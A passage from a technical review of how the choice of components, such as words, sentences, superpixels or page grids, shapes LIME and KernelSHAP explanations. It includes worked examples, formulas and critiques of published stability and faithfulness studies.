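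Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Across 50 runs, LIME consistently selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They considered these explanations trustworthy, partly because they varied so little. This seems too generous, since any bias from the choice of components would be the same in every run.

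Later studies found LIME's explanations quite unstable. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data, with 1,000 samples per run. Only three features consistently appeared in the top five, and their order changed between runs. *SAM* (2020) reports that LIME's maps for images often change with the random seed, and Telnoff and colleagues measured an average rank correlation of only 0.43 between runs on documents segmented with quick shift. For text, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compares explanations from the default 5,000 samples with those from other sample sizes. Similarity fell by 16% to 28.5% on average, with larger drops for longer documents. On film reviews, when there were fewer than about 4,000 samples, small changes in the number made a large difference to the explanations, which became more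 stable as the number grew.

*GLIME* reports some of the worst instability. In tests on 100 photographs, the average overlap between the 20 highest-ranked superpixels from two runs was equivalent to sharing about 11 of the 20, even with more than 2,000 samples. The tests used a bandwidth of 0.25, which *GLIME* describes as LIME's default. But *GLIME*'s formula uses straight-line distance, which gives a picture with one superpixel turned off a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. LIME's public code uses cosine distance, which gives far larger weights, so the experiment probably overstates how unstable that code is with its default settings.

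*GLIME* argues that its on/off sampler needs fewer samples than LIME by comparing upper bounds on the number each method needs, but either bound may be far more than necessary. The experiments are better evidence, since the on/off sampler gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples. However, both methods converge to the same limit, $\beta(P)$. The on/off sampler converges faster, which reduces noise but doesn't change any component bias.

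Zhou and colleagues instead use the data to choose the number of samples. Their method adds features to the explanation one at a time. At each step it compares the two strongest candidates and tests whether the gap between them is large enough that the same one would lead in a repeated run. If the gap is too small, the method estimates how many samples the test needs and starts again with that many. For instance, if the gap is half as large as the test requires, the method needs four times as many samples. This is far more practical than the theorem's bound, although *BayLIME* (2020) warns that extra queries may be impractical when users need a fast answer.

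Zhou and colleagues also set a maximum number of samples, because the test might never settle a tie. In the three-component example, $b$ and $c$ are tied when kept separate, because their limiting coefficients are identical. With $K = 2$, LIME would always show $a$, and the second component would be $b$ or $c$ by chance. No number of samples would make that choice stable, but merging $b$ and $c$ would remove the tie.

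### KernelSHAP has the same dependence

KernelSHAP is probably the best-known relative of LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced it, describes it as "Linear LIME + Shapley values". It switches components on and off and fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares, as LIME does. The main difference is the weight. For a sample with $k$ of its $d$ components on, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives it as proportional to

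$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

With this weight, the coefficients are Shapley values. A component's Shapley value is the change in the output when that component is switched on, averaged over every possible order of switching on all the components one at a time.

KernelSHAP's weight is infinite when all components are on or all are off, so its surrogate must match the black box exactly on those two inputs, which LIME doesn't require. In the three-component example, the black box and KernelSHAP's surrogate both give 1.0 for the original input, but LIME's equal-weight surrogate gives 0.925. KernelSHAP also gives more weight to samples with nearly all or nearly none of the components on. With 72 components, the 72 samples with exactly one component off have about 18 times as much total weight as all the samples with 36 off.

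None of this removes the dependence on components. For $f = 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.3bc$, KernelSHAP gives the same coefficients as LIME with equal weights for all three partitions. The two methods differ when three parts interact. If the output is 1 when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all present and 0 otherwise, the results are:

| Components | LIME, equal weights | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
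| $a$, $bc$ | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Merging $b$ and $c$ raises the coefficient of $a$ under both methods, even though $a$ is unchanged. A user who compared the coefficients of $a$ in two explanations with different partitions could wrongly conclude that the black box had come to rely more on $a$.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds confidence intervals and an automatic choice of sample size, and suggests that similar tools could work for LIME. A narrow confidence interval would only show that the estimate is close to the value it would converge to with more samples, given the chosen components.

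Garreau and von Luxburg note that KernelSHAP, unlike LIME, does not divide numerical columns in a table into ranges, so bin boundaries cannot affect its results. The user still has to decide whether two related columns count as one component or two. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, by how they remove features, what model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Its scheme has no category for how the input is divided into features.

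## What can an explanation not express, given its components?

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that LIME cannot explain with superpixels. The model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every superpixel in such a photograph has the same tint, so none contributes more to the label than any other, and a list of superpixels cannot show that colour is the reason for the label.

LIME still returns a number for every superpixel. Suppose the photograph has 72 superpixels of equal size, switched-off superpixels turn grey, and all samples have equal weight. If the model's score is the share of the picture that is sepia, each superpixel gets a coefficient of 1/72, or about 0.014. If the model returns 1 when at least half of the picture is sepia and 0 otherwise, each gets about 0.09. Either way, all 72 superpixels have the same coefficient. A user who asks for the top ten, as Ribeiro and colleagues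 did in their image example, would see ten patches chosen more or less arbitrarily, perhaps a hat and part of a wall, and could easily think of reasons why they look old.

Measuring local fidelity doesn't reveal the problem. When the score is the share of sepia, the surrogate matches the model on every sample, so $R^2$ is 1.

### Properties that no component carries

If two black boxes agree on all of the altered inputs, LIME gives them the same explanation, however much they differ elsewhere.

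Text length is a simple example of something that word components cannot express. Suppose one model gives any review a score of 0.5 plus 0.02 for each word. A second model starts at 0.5 and adds 0.02 only for the words "slow", "but", "gripping" and "thriller". For the review "slow but gripping thriller", the two models return the same scores on all 16 on/off vectors, so LIME gives each word +0.02 for both models. A reader would probably conclude that the model favours these words. That is correct for the second model, but the first would give the same score to any other four words.

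LIME's explanations also can't express the effect of word order, because LIME deletes words but never rearranges them. It can't turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog". *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) points out that single-word components lose the influence of word order and of words appearing together. It suggests adding groups of neighbouring words as components, which helps with short phrases but not with the order of a whole argument. Similarly, LIME can remove a superpixel from an image but can't move it, so it never queries a face classifier on a picture with the mouth above the eyes.

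By default, LIME removes every copy of a word together, so an explanation cannot show that the third "very" in a review mattered more than the first. It also cannot show the effect of a word missing from the document because, as Mardaoui and Garreau note, every sample contains only words from the original. If a spam filter penalises emails that lack a greeting, every sample of an email without one gets the same penalty, which ends up in the surrogate's intercept instead of in any word's coefficient.

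Sokol and Flach conclude that the choice of components "defines the question that the explanation answers". A user who already suspected that the sepia model relied on tone could define a single component, "sepia tone", and switch it off by neutralising the colours. LIME would then give that component a large coefficient. But the user has to think of the property first, and the superpixel explanation is little help in finding it.

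### "Not good"

Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a linear surrogate may be unable to match a black box that is highly non-linear even close to the input. This is a separate limit, because the components may be adequate even when the surrogate is not. Imagining a complete table of the black box's outputs for every on/off vector is one way to distinguish the two limits. For the sepia model, even this table would have no column for colour. For a model that reacts to combinations of words, the table would contain the whole pattern, but one coefficient per word may be too few to describe it.

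Take a sentiment classifier that gives these positive scores to the text "not good" and its altered copies:

| "not" | "good" | Positive score | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | 0.225 |
| off | on | 1 | 0.775 |
| on | off | 0.4 | 0.175 |
| off | off | 0.5 | 0.725 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is again the difference between two means. The coefficient is $0.20 - 0.75 = -0.55$ for "not" and $0.50 - 0.45 = +0.05$ for "good". The surrogate is off by 0.225 in every row, and its $R^2$ is 0.60.

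The coefficient of "not" is a reasonable summary of the word's effect, because "not" lowers the score whether or not "good" is present. The coefficient of "good" is a poor summary, because adding "good" raises the score by 0.5 without "not" but lowers it by 0.4 with "not". The average of the two is +0.05, which suggests that "good" hardly matters. It also has the wrong sign for "not good", the text LIME is supposed to explain, because deleting "good" from that text raises the score from 0 to 0.4.

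If "not good" is a single component, only the first and last rows remain. The phrase gets a coefficient of −0.5, and the surrogate fits perfectly. The explanation correctly shows that the phrase counts against a positive prediction, which is probably what most users want to know. However, it would be the same for a faulty classifier that treated "good" as a negative word and ignored "not". Separate word components could reveal that fault, because LIME would query the classifier on "good" alone.

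A third option is to keep the words separate and give the surrogate a term for the pair:

$$g = 0.5 - 0.1\,z'_{\text{not}} + 0.5\,z'_{\text{good}} - 0.9\,z'_{\text{not}}\,z'_{\text{good}}$$

This explanation matches all four rows, and the −0.9 shows that "not" reverses the effect of "good". It is the most informative of the three, but it doesn't scale well. A document with 72 distinct words has 2,556 pairs, and some effects involve three or more words.

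*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word, such as LIME, gave positive credit to both "never" and "fails". The credit for "fails" makes sense only next to "never", because hiding "never" turned the classifier's score from positive to negative. The paper's method, also called SPEX, searches for a small number of influential combinations and identified "never fails" as a pair.

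### What theory guarantees for words

Mardaoui and Garreau studied models simple enough that they could calculate LIME's coefficients exactly, including some that test only whether certain words are present. If a model returns 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, that word's coefficient converges to 1 and every other word's converges to 0.

Now suppose the model returns 1 only when $p$ particular words are all present. With equal weights, a sample of a long document keeps all $p$ words with a probability of about $1/(p+1)$. The theory then gives each of the required words a coefficient of roughly

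$$6\left(\frac{1}{p+1} - \frac{1}{p+2}\right) = \frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

which is 0.5 for two words, 0.3 for three and 0.2 for four. The coefficients of all other words are close to zero. Mardaoui and Garreau consider this a satisfying property, because the words that matter to the model stand out.

One of their examples is a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". By additivity, the formula gives about $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ for "food" and $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ for each of the other two words. These are the right words, and "food" should get the largest number because it is sufficient alone. But if a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them would leave the output at 1, so 0.7 is not the amount the output would drop if "food" were removed.

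The coefficients also don't identify the rule by which a model combines words. One model might output 1 only when two words are both present, another when either is present, and a third might add 0.5 for each. In a long document, with equal sample weights, LIME gives both words a coefficient of 0.5 for all three models. With LIME's default weights, the coefficients are about 0.63, 0.37 and 0.50 per word, respectively, but a user can't tell which rule produced a given number. The theory therefore supports using LIME to find influential words more than to learn how a model combines them.

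For a linear model whose inputs are TF-IDF values (the rescaled word frequencies described earlier), Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the word's contribution to the original score. The factor is above 1 because deleting other words increases the rescaled values of those that remain. It is approximately the same for every word, so the coefficients rank the words in the same order as their contributions. Mardaoui and Garreau derived this result for a very large bandwidth, but it closely matched 100 runs at the default bandwidth on a document with 29 distinct words.

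Words were suitable components for explaining the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". The classifier was a support vector machine trained on single words, so its inputs matched LIME's components, and deleting "Posting" tested a feature the model used. LIME didn't show how unevenly the word was spread across the two classes in the training data, but it showed which word to look up. Ribeiro and colleagues add that removing the message headers wouldn't have been enough, because the classifier also picked up the names of frequent posters.

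If LIME had used whole paragraphs as components, it might have shown that the header mattered without showing which words were responsible. There is little reason to use components larger than single words for a classifier trained on single words, but a language model has no such obvious unit.

### Components for language models

A language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input may contain a short question followed by many pages of retrieved text. The components could be tokens, sentences or whole passages. The number explained is usually the probability that the model would write the same response again.

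*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies a close relative of LIME to this problem. It divides the supplied text into sentences, keeps each sentence with probability one half in each sample, and records the probability of the original response. It then fits a sparse linear surrogate, with all samples weighted equally, to the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and a linear model's output need not. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 samples were enough for an accurate surrogate, because two sentences accounted for most of the effect. When few sentences matter, the number of samples needed grows only slowly with the length of the text.

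Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the surrogate by removing random sets of sentences and comparing the predicted and actual probabilities of the response. The rank correlation between the two was high across their datasets. When they used single words as components on DROP, a set of questions that require reading and arithmetic, the method still matched or beat the alternatives, but the rank correlation was lower than with sentences. They offer two possible reasons: a statement may depend on many words but only a few sentences, and words probably depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

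Word components did allow more precise explanations than sentence components. For a question about field goals in an American football report, the highest-scoring component was the number "26" in "26-yard field goal". A sentence component could only have pointed to the whole sentence, which also names the kicker and his team.

*ContextCite* suggests that linear surrogates are fairly reliable when the components are sentences, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also reports that they often predict the effects of removals well. But rank correlation is a lenient test. In the "not good" example, the surrogate's rank correlation with the true scores is 0.8, even though it gives "good" the wrong sign for the original text.

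*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used $R^2$ instead and found a larger gap between a sparse linear surrogate and one that includes combinations of components. The components were words for film reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. With more samples, the linear surrogate stopped improving while the other kept improving. On average, the surrogate with combinations was about 15% to 25% more accurate. Switching from words to sentences therefore doesn't remove interactions, which is unsurprising when an answer needs two facts from different sentences.

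The extra accuracy requires many queries and terms. At Butler and colleagues' largest setting, a review of 256 words needs about 16,400 queries. They also needed around 200 terms to preserve the surrogate's accuracy. They describe this as sparse, which it is compared with all possible combinations, but few people could read a list of 200 terms as an explanation.

### Overlapping passages

Retrieved passages often repeat one another, which dilutes their coefficients just as it does those of "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful". If $k$ passages contain a fact and the model needs only one of them, each gets a coefficient of $1/2^{k-1}$ when every passage is kept with probability 1/2. Each passage therefore appears less important as more passages support the answer. A single passage gets 1, but if five contain the fact, each gets only about 0.06.

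Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear surrogate to fail in this situation and recommend testing it on samples left out of the fit. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) raises a related objection, that KernelSHAP assumes documents are independent. Documents retrieved for the same question usually overlap. Calculating Shapley values exactly is feasible with about six documents, but this would only remove the approximation error, and overlapping documents would still share the credit.

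Sentences can also depend on their neighbours. If one sentence introduces Charlie and the next begins with "He", deleting the first may make "He" refer to someone else. The first sentence's coefficient then includes the effect of changing the second sentence's meaning.

### Starting with sentences and refining

Because neither small nor large components are always better, some methods use both. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) first scores sentences, then divides a few of them into phrases or words and scores those. Its LIME-like version, C-LIME, draws samples in proportion to the number of components, for example ten per component, and changes only a few components at a time. *AttriBoT* (2024) also works from larger to smaller units, mainly to reduce the number of model calls.

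This approach can miss effects that cancel if it refines only the sentences with the largest scores. A sentence containing both "slow" and "gripping" might score near zero, so the method would never examine the two words that matter most. C-LIME can also miss repeated information because it makes only small changes. If five passages contain the same fact and C-LIME never removes more than three components at once, all five will score zero.

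Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their explanations by removing the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. On one set of news summaries, C-LIME scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP, which groups tokens automatically, scored 10.7. On question answering, the scores were closer, at 61.2 and 59.4. These comparisons change both the components and the algorithm, so they can't show how much the components contributed. C-LIME also did better than a standard version of LIME with the same components, which suggests that at least part of the improvement came from the sampling and fitting.

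They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners whether they preferred explanations at the sentence level or at several levels, and found no significant difference. This is evidence about preferences, not accuracy, but it gives little reason to use finer components by default.

*Tokengeist* (2026) compares sentences and words more directly, as components for tracing an AI agent's output back through a conversation. Sentences worked better for a method based on average attention (how strongly the model's internal weights link one token to another), improving the score for tracing the correct links by 0.16 on one dataset. Words worked better for AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the text, and raised the share of correct sources found by 0.28 on another dataset. *Tokengeist* suggests that smaller pieces give AttnTrace finer control over what each sample includes. The tests covered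 only 20 conversations, so the exact figures may not hold up, but they suggest that a result about components for one method may not apply to another.

Citations that a model writes itself are meant to support a statement and need not show what caused it. Smaller units aren't reliably better for these citations either. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that citation quality was lowest for single sentences and highest for paragraphs. Its explanation is that a sentence often can't support a claim without the sentences around it.

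### Causes outside the supplied text

None of these components can represent what a language model learned in training. If the model already knows a fact, removing the passage that contains it may not change its answer. *ContextCite* gives an example in which a model was asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented. The model answered correctly, but the highest score for any sentence was only 0.04. It may well have known the answer from training, although the scores could also be low because the article repeats the information.

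Earlier parts of a response can also cause later ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. The age follows from the birth year already in the response. Since the components cover only the supplied text, the explanation of the age may show no source, even though the birth year came from that text.

An explanation also depends on which part of the response the user asks about. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether various methods could detect if a model had used the supplied text or relied on its own knowledge. It measured success by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the text at the single disputed token gave 0.79. A similar comparison over the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, and methods that score whole passages gave 0.59 to 0.67. A sentence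 may contain one word that came from a passage and twenty that the model would have written anyway, and averaging over all of them can hide the passage's effect on that one word.

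## How do the size and boundaries of image segments change the explanation?

LIME uses a segmentation algorithm to divide an image into components, because images have no ready-made units as text has words. Small segments can split an object that the black box recognises only as a whole, leaving each piece with a tiny coefficient. Large segments can combine evidence for and against a prediction, so LIME reports only the difference. Which problem is worse depends on the black box.

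### How quick shift and SLIC form segments

Quick shift, LIME's default algorithm for images, treats each pixel as a point with a position and a colour. According to the documentation of VLFeat, a computer-vision library, the algorithm first estimates the density around each pixel, which is high if many nearby pixels have similar colours. It then links each pixel to the closest one with a higher density, counting differences in both position and colour as distance. Cutting every link longer than a chosen threshold leaves separate groups of linked pixels, which are the segments.

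A row of six pixels might have brightness 10, 11, 10, 60, 60 and 60. The second pixel has the highest density among the dark three, and the fifth has the highest among the bright three. The links within each group are between 1 and 1.5 long, but the one link between the groups is about 49 long because of the jump in brightness. A threshold of 10 cuts that link and gives two segments, while a threshold of 60 leaves all six pixels in one segment.

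Vedaldi and Soatto (2008), in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking*, present this as a trade-off between too little and too much fragmentation. However, a user can't set the exact number of segments in quick shift, because it also depends on the picture. Garreau and Mardaoui averaged about 60 segments per photograph.

The other common choice is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which lets the user set the approximate number of segments, $k$. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) describe it in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. For an image with $N$ pixels, SLIC places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$ and moves each one slightly so that it doesn't start on an edge. It assigns every pixel to the closest of the nearby centres, moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats these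 two steps about ten times. It then adds stray pixels to a neighbouring segment.

"Closest" again combines colour and position:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, and $m$ is a compactness setting. Achanta and colleagues set $m$ to 10 by default and suggest a range from 1 to 40.

Suppose a 300 × 300 image has 100 centres, spaced 30 pixels apart. One pixel is 15 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 20, and 25 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 5. At $m = 10$, the combined distances are 20.6 to A and 9.7 to B, so the pixel joins B. At $m = 40$, they are 28.3 and 33.7, so it joins A. The pixel's component therefore depends on $m$, a setting the user may never have looked at.

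Achanta and colleagues tested these algorithms on 300 photographs, each with object edges marked by about ten people. With about 500 superpixels per picture, SLIC's boundaries matched 82% of the marked edges and quick shift's matched 79%. This test suits many uses of superpixels, but a classifier may respond to a texture or to part of an object, so segments that follow the edges people see may not match what the classifier uses.

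### When segments split a shape

Garreau and Mardaoui study a simple black-box model that detects a fixed shape in a greyscale image. It returns 1 if every pixel in the shape is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the shape is present and LIME paints switched-off segments black, switching off any segment that contains part of the shape changes the output to 0.

If the shape lies across $p$ segments, LIME's coefficient for each of them follows from the difference between two averages. With one of these segments on, the output is 1 only when the other $p - 1$ are also on, which happens with probability $1/2^{p-1}$. With that segment off, the output is always 0. With equal sample weights, the coefficient is therefore

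$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

The table shows how quickly this shrinks. Its last two columns assume 1,000 samples.

| Segments containing part of the shape | Coefficient of each | Their sum | Samples showing the whole shape | Standard error of each coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | about 500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | about 250 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | about 31 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | about 1 | 0.002 |

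LIME's default weights have little effect here. In a photograph with 72 superpixels, they raise the coefficient for a shape split across five superpixels from 0.06 to about 0.07. Garreau and Mardaoui also ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples per run, and the coefficients agreed with the theory.

When the shape covers ten segments, the coefficient is about the same size as its standard error. LIME always includes the original picture, which shows the whole shape, but in about 38% of runs none of the other 999 samples would show all of it. The only non-zero output would then come from the original picture, where every segment is on, so LIME would give all the segments roughly the same small coefficient. If one other sample did show the whole shape, about half of the irrelevant segments would also be on in that sample, and their coefficients would be roughly equal to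 those of the ten relevant ones.

With about 9,000 samples, each relevant segment's coefficient would be three times its standard error, which should be enough to tell most of the relevant segments from the rest. But each coefficient would still be 0.002, whereas it would be 1 for a single segment containing the whole shape.

Even if 99% of the shape lies in one segment and 1% in its neighbour, each segment gets a coefficient of 0.5, because switching off either one changes the output to 0. Moving a boundary by a few pixels can therefore halve a coefficient, and quick shift's random seed, which changes between runs, may be enough to move it.

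This black box is an extreme case. If a model's score were the share of the shape that is visible, ten equal pieces would get 0.1 each, which still add up to 1. Real image classifiers are probably somewhere in between. A network may still recognise a dog when its tail is missing, but not when half of its body is hidden in scattered patches. The loss from splitting is determined by how much the network's score depends on the parts appearing together, which is usually unknown before the network has been explained.

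### When a segment contains opposing evidence

Segments that are too large cause a different problem, which is easiest to see with a linear model. This kind of model multiplies the brightness $x_u$ of each pixel $u$ by a fixed weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's limiting coefficient for segment $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{segment } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u)$$

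where $r_u$ is the brightness of the pixel that replaces $u$ when the segment is off. If the replacement is black, $r_u$ is 0, and the coefficient is the segment's total contribution to the score.

Suppose one segment covers a dog's head and collar. The head has 100 pixels with a weight of +0.004 each, the collar has 95 pixels with a weight of −0.004 each, and every pixel has a brightness of 1. The head contributes +0.40 and the collar −0.38, so the segment gets a coefficient of +0.02. A patch of grass that contributes +0.03 would rank above it. A user would probably conclude that the head and collar hardly matter, although covering the collar alone would raise the score by 0.38.

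Taking more samples or narrowing the neighbourhood wouldn't help, because the formula already gives the limit for many samples and doesn't depend on the bandwidth. Measuring local fidelity wouldn't reveal the problem either. The surrogate matches a linear model exactly on every sample, so $R^2$ is 1 whether or not the head and collar share a segment.

It's less clear how well the formula describes real networks. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this by replacing each network with a linear approximation, based on how quickly its output changes as the picture fades into the replacement image. They compared the approximation's five highest-ranked superpixels with LIME's. For a network with one hidden layer and images of 32 × 32 pixels, the two lists were almost identical. For a 12-layer network, the overlap was equivalent to about four of the five. For InceptionV3, a much larger network tested on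 full-size photographs, it was between two and three. Random selection would give an overlap of less than one.

The sizes of the coefficients also differed considerably, so the linear formula can't replace LIME for large networks. But it gives many of the same superpixels as LIME, which suggests that these networks add up evidence within a segment to some extent, and that opposing evidence can cancel in them too.

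Dividing a segment into smaller ones separates opposing evidence, but it also makes a boundary more likely to cut through something the network can detect only when it is whole. No single segment size therefore suits both a linear model and the shape detector. Smaller segments always give a more detailed explanation of a linear model, but they can make the right explanation of the shape detector almost impossible to find.

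### Comparing explanations with regions marked by a person

One early way to choose a segmentation was to check whether LIME's explanation agreed with a person's judgment. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. It reached 96% accuracy on test images.

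They selected 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection, and kept the 85 that the network classified correctly. For each image, they compared LIME's most important superpixel with a region marked by hand. The score was the area the two shared, divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

| Segmentation method | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
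| Quick shift, LIME's standard version | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb (links similar neighbouring pixels) | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quick shift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed (grows regions outwards from markers) | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Schallner and colleagues conclude that other methods suit LIME better than quick shift, but their results suggest that the settings mattered more than the algorithm. Tuning quick shift raised its overlap with the marked region by 0.37, and switching from tuned quick shift to the best alternative added only another 0.09. Segment size could explain much of this, because a superpixel with twice the area of the marked region can't have an overlap above 0.5, however well LIME ranks it.

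They also tuned the methods to maximise the same overlap they then reported, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on new images. The highest scores are hard to believe in any case. Two circles with the same centre and radii of 10 and 11 pixels have an overlap of only 0.83, so an average of 0.98 would require almost perfect agreement with an outline drawn by hand. The scores may be this high because the calculation also counted pixels outside both regions as agreement, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

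Even a reliable overlap score would measure the wrong thing for many purposes. If the network had learned to recognise infected cells by a stain at the edge of the image, a correct explanation would highlight the stain and score 0. Choosing the segmentation with the highest overlap would then favour explanations that hide the network's reliance on the stain. Agreement with a person is good evidence about an explanation only when there are other reasons to believe that the model and the person use the same regions.

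Schallner and colleagues caution that their ranking may not hold for other kinds of images. They expect compact watershed to do worse when the important features are large and uneven, and they recommend that experts in each field evaluate the methods on their own images.

### Text blocks, superpixels and grids on scanned pages

Telnoff and colleagues measured how explanations depend on the segmentation without using human annotations as the standard. They trained ResNet-50 on 320,000 greyscale pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which have similar layouts and which the network often confused.

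The study compared nine partitions of each page. Two came from quick shift and SLIC. A third used text-recognition software to draw a box around each block of text and made each box a component. A fourth was a 4 × 4 grid that ignored the contents of the page. The other five kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with grids ranging from a single cell to 30 × 10.

LIME switched components off by coin flip, painted them black, and fitted a linear surrogate with no penalty to between 100 and 8,000 samples. Telnoff and colleagues kept the partition fixed between runs and measured agreement by the average rank correlation between explanations. They also reported $R^2$ and two scores based on LIME's ranking of the components. The insertion score is the network's average output as components are added back to a fully masked page, most important first, so higher is better. The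 deletion score is the average output as components are removed from the original page in the same order, so lower is better.

| Partition | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick shift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one cell | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
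| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Quick shift did badly on agreement and insertion. Its low deletion score of 0.07 is weak evidence of a good explanation because its insertion score was almost the same. The network's output was low on average whether the important fragments were removed first or restored first. This suggests that the network needed a nearly complete page to give a high output, and that black fragments scattered over the page lowered the output in almost any order. This behavior resembles that of the shape detector, whose output is 0 unless every piece is visible.

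Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segmentation is the main influence on how well repeated runs agree, and that partitions based on the document's structure give more stable and faithful explanations. The first conclusion is well supported for these pages. However, the gains in stability and faithfulness could come from following the layout or from having fewer components, because text boxes follow the layout and also tend to divide the page into fewer components.

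### How much of the gain comes from having fewer components?

The plain grid, which had the highest agreement despite ignoring the layout, is the best evidence that the number of components matters. The mixed partitions also support this, because they all contain the same text boxes, yet agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.62 as the grid around the boxes became finer. With a 10 × 10 grid around the boxes, agreement was already slightly lower than with SLIC.

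A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose LIME draws $n$ samples with equal weights and switches $d$ components on and off by fair coin flips. Let $V$ be the variance of the black box's output over the samples. Each component adds $\beta_j^2/4$ to the variance of the surrogate's output, which is $R^2 V$ in total, so the average squared coefficient is $4R^2V/d$. The squared standard error of each coefficient is $4(1-R^2)V/n$. If the coefficients average about zero, the expected correlation between two runs is

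$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{d}{n}\cdot\dfrac{1-R^2}{R^2}}$$

With 1,000 samples and an $R^2$ of 0.3, this gives an agreement of 0.96 for 16 components, 0.81 for 100 and 0.59 for 300. Agreement in the study was 0.975 for the plain grid of 16 cells, 0.76 for text boxes with a 10 × 10 grid, and 0.62 for text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid. The match is partly luck, since the study varied the number of samples and the mixed partitions don't contain exactly 100 or 300 components. Still, the number of components could explain most of the fall in agreement, even if all the partitions followed the layout equally well.

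Telnoff and colleagues found that agreement fell as the number of segments in an image rose, and that partitions with more segments needed more samples to become stable. Their results therefore don't establish that SLIC is less stable because its segments ignore the layout. Comparing text boxes with the same number of SLIC segments would be a better test.

The layout may matter more for the other scores. Text boxes did better than the plain grid on both insertion (0.76 versus 0.59) and deletion (0.03 versus 0.13). We would expect this if grid cells mix informative text with unrelated material. (The paper's discussion gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389, but its table gives 0.126.)

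However, these scores also depend on whether the rest of the page is a component. When the text boxes are the only components, the blank paper between them apparently stays white in every sample. Adding the rest of the page as one more component, while keeping the same text boxes, lowered the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18 and raised the deletion score from 0.03 to 0.36. That drop in insertion score is larger than the difference between text boxes and SLIC. The plain grid, SLIC and quick shift all let LIME black out the paper, so at least part of the advantage of the text boxes probably comes from keeping the paper visible.

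The partition with the rest of the page as one cell also had the highest $R^2$ in the study, 0.57, and the worst deletion score. A surrogate that fits its samples well can still rank the components poorly. Among the finest mixed partitions, $R^2$ rose slightly as agreement fell. Some of that rise is probably overfitting, because without a penalty each additional coefficient lets the surrogate fit its samples a little better, even if the component has no effect.

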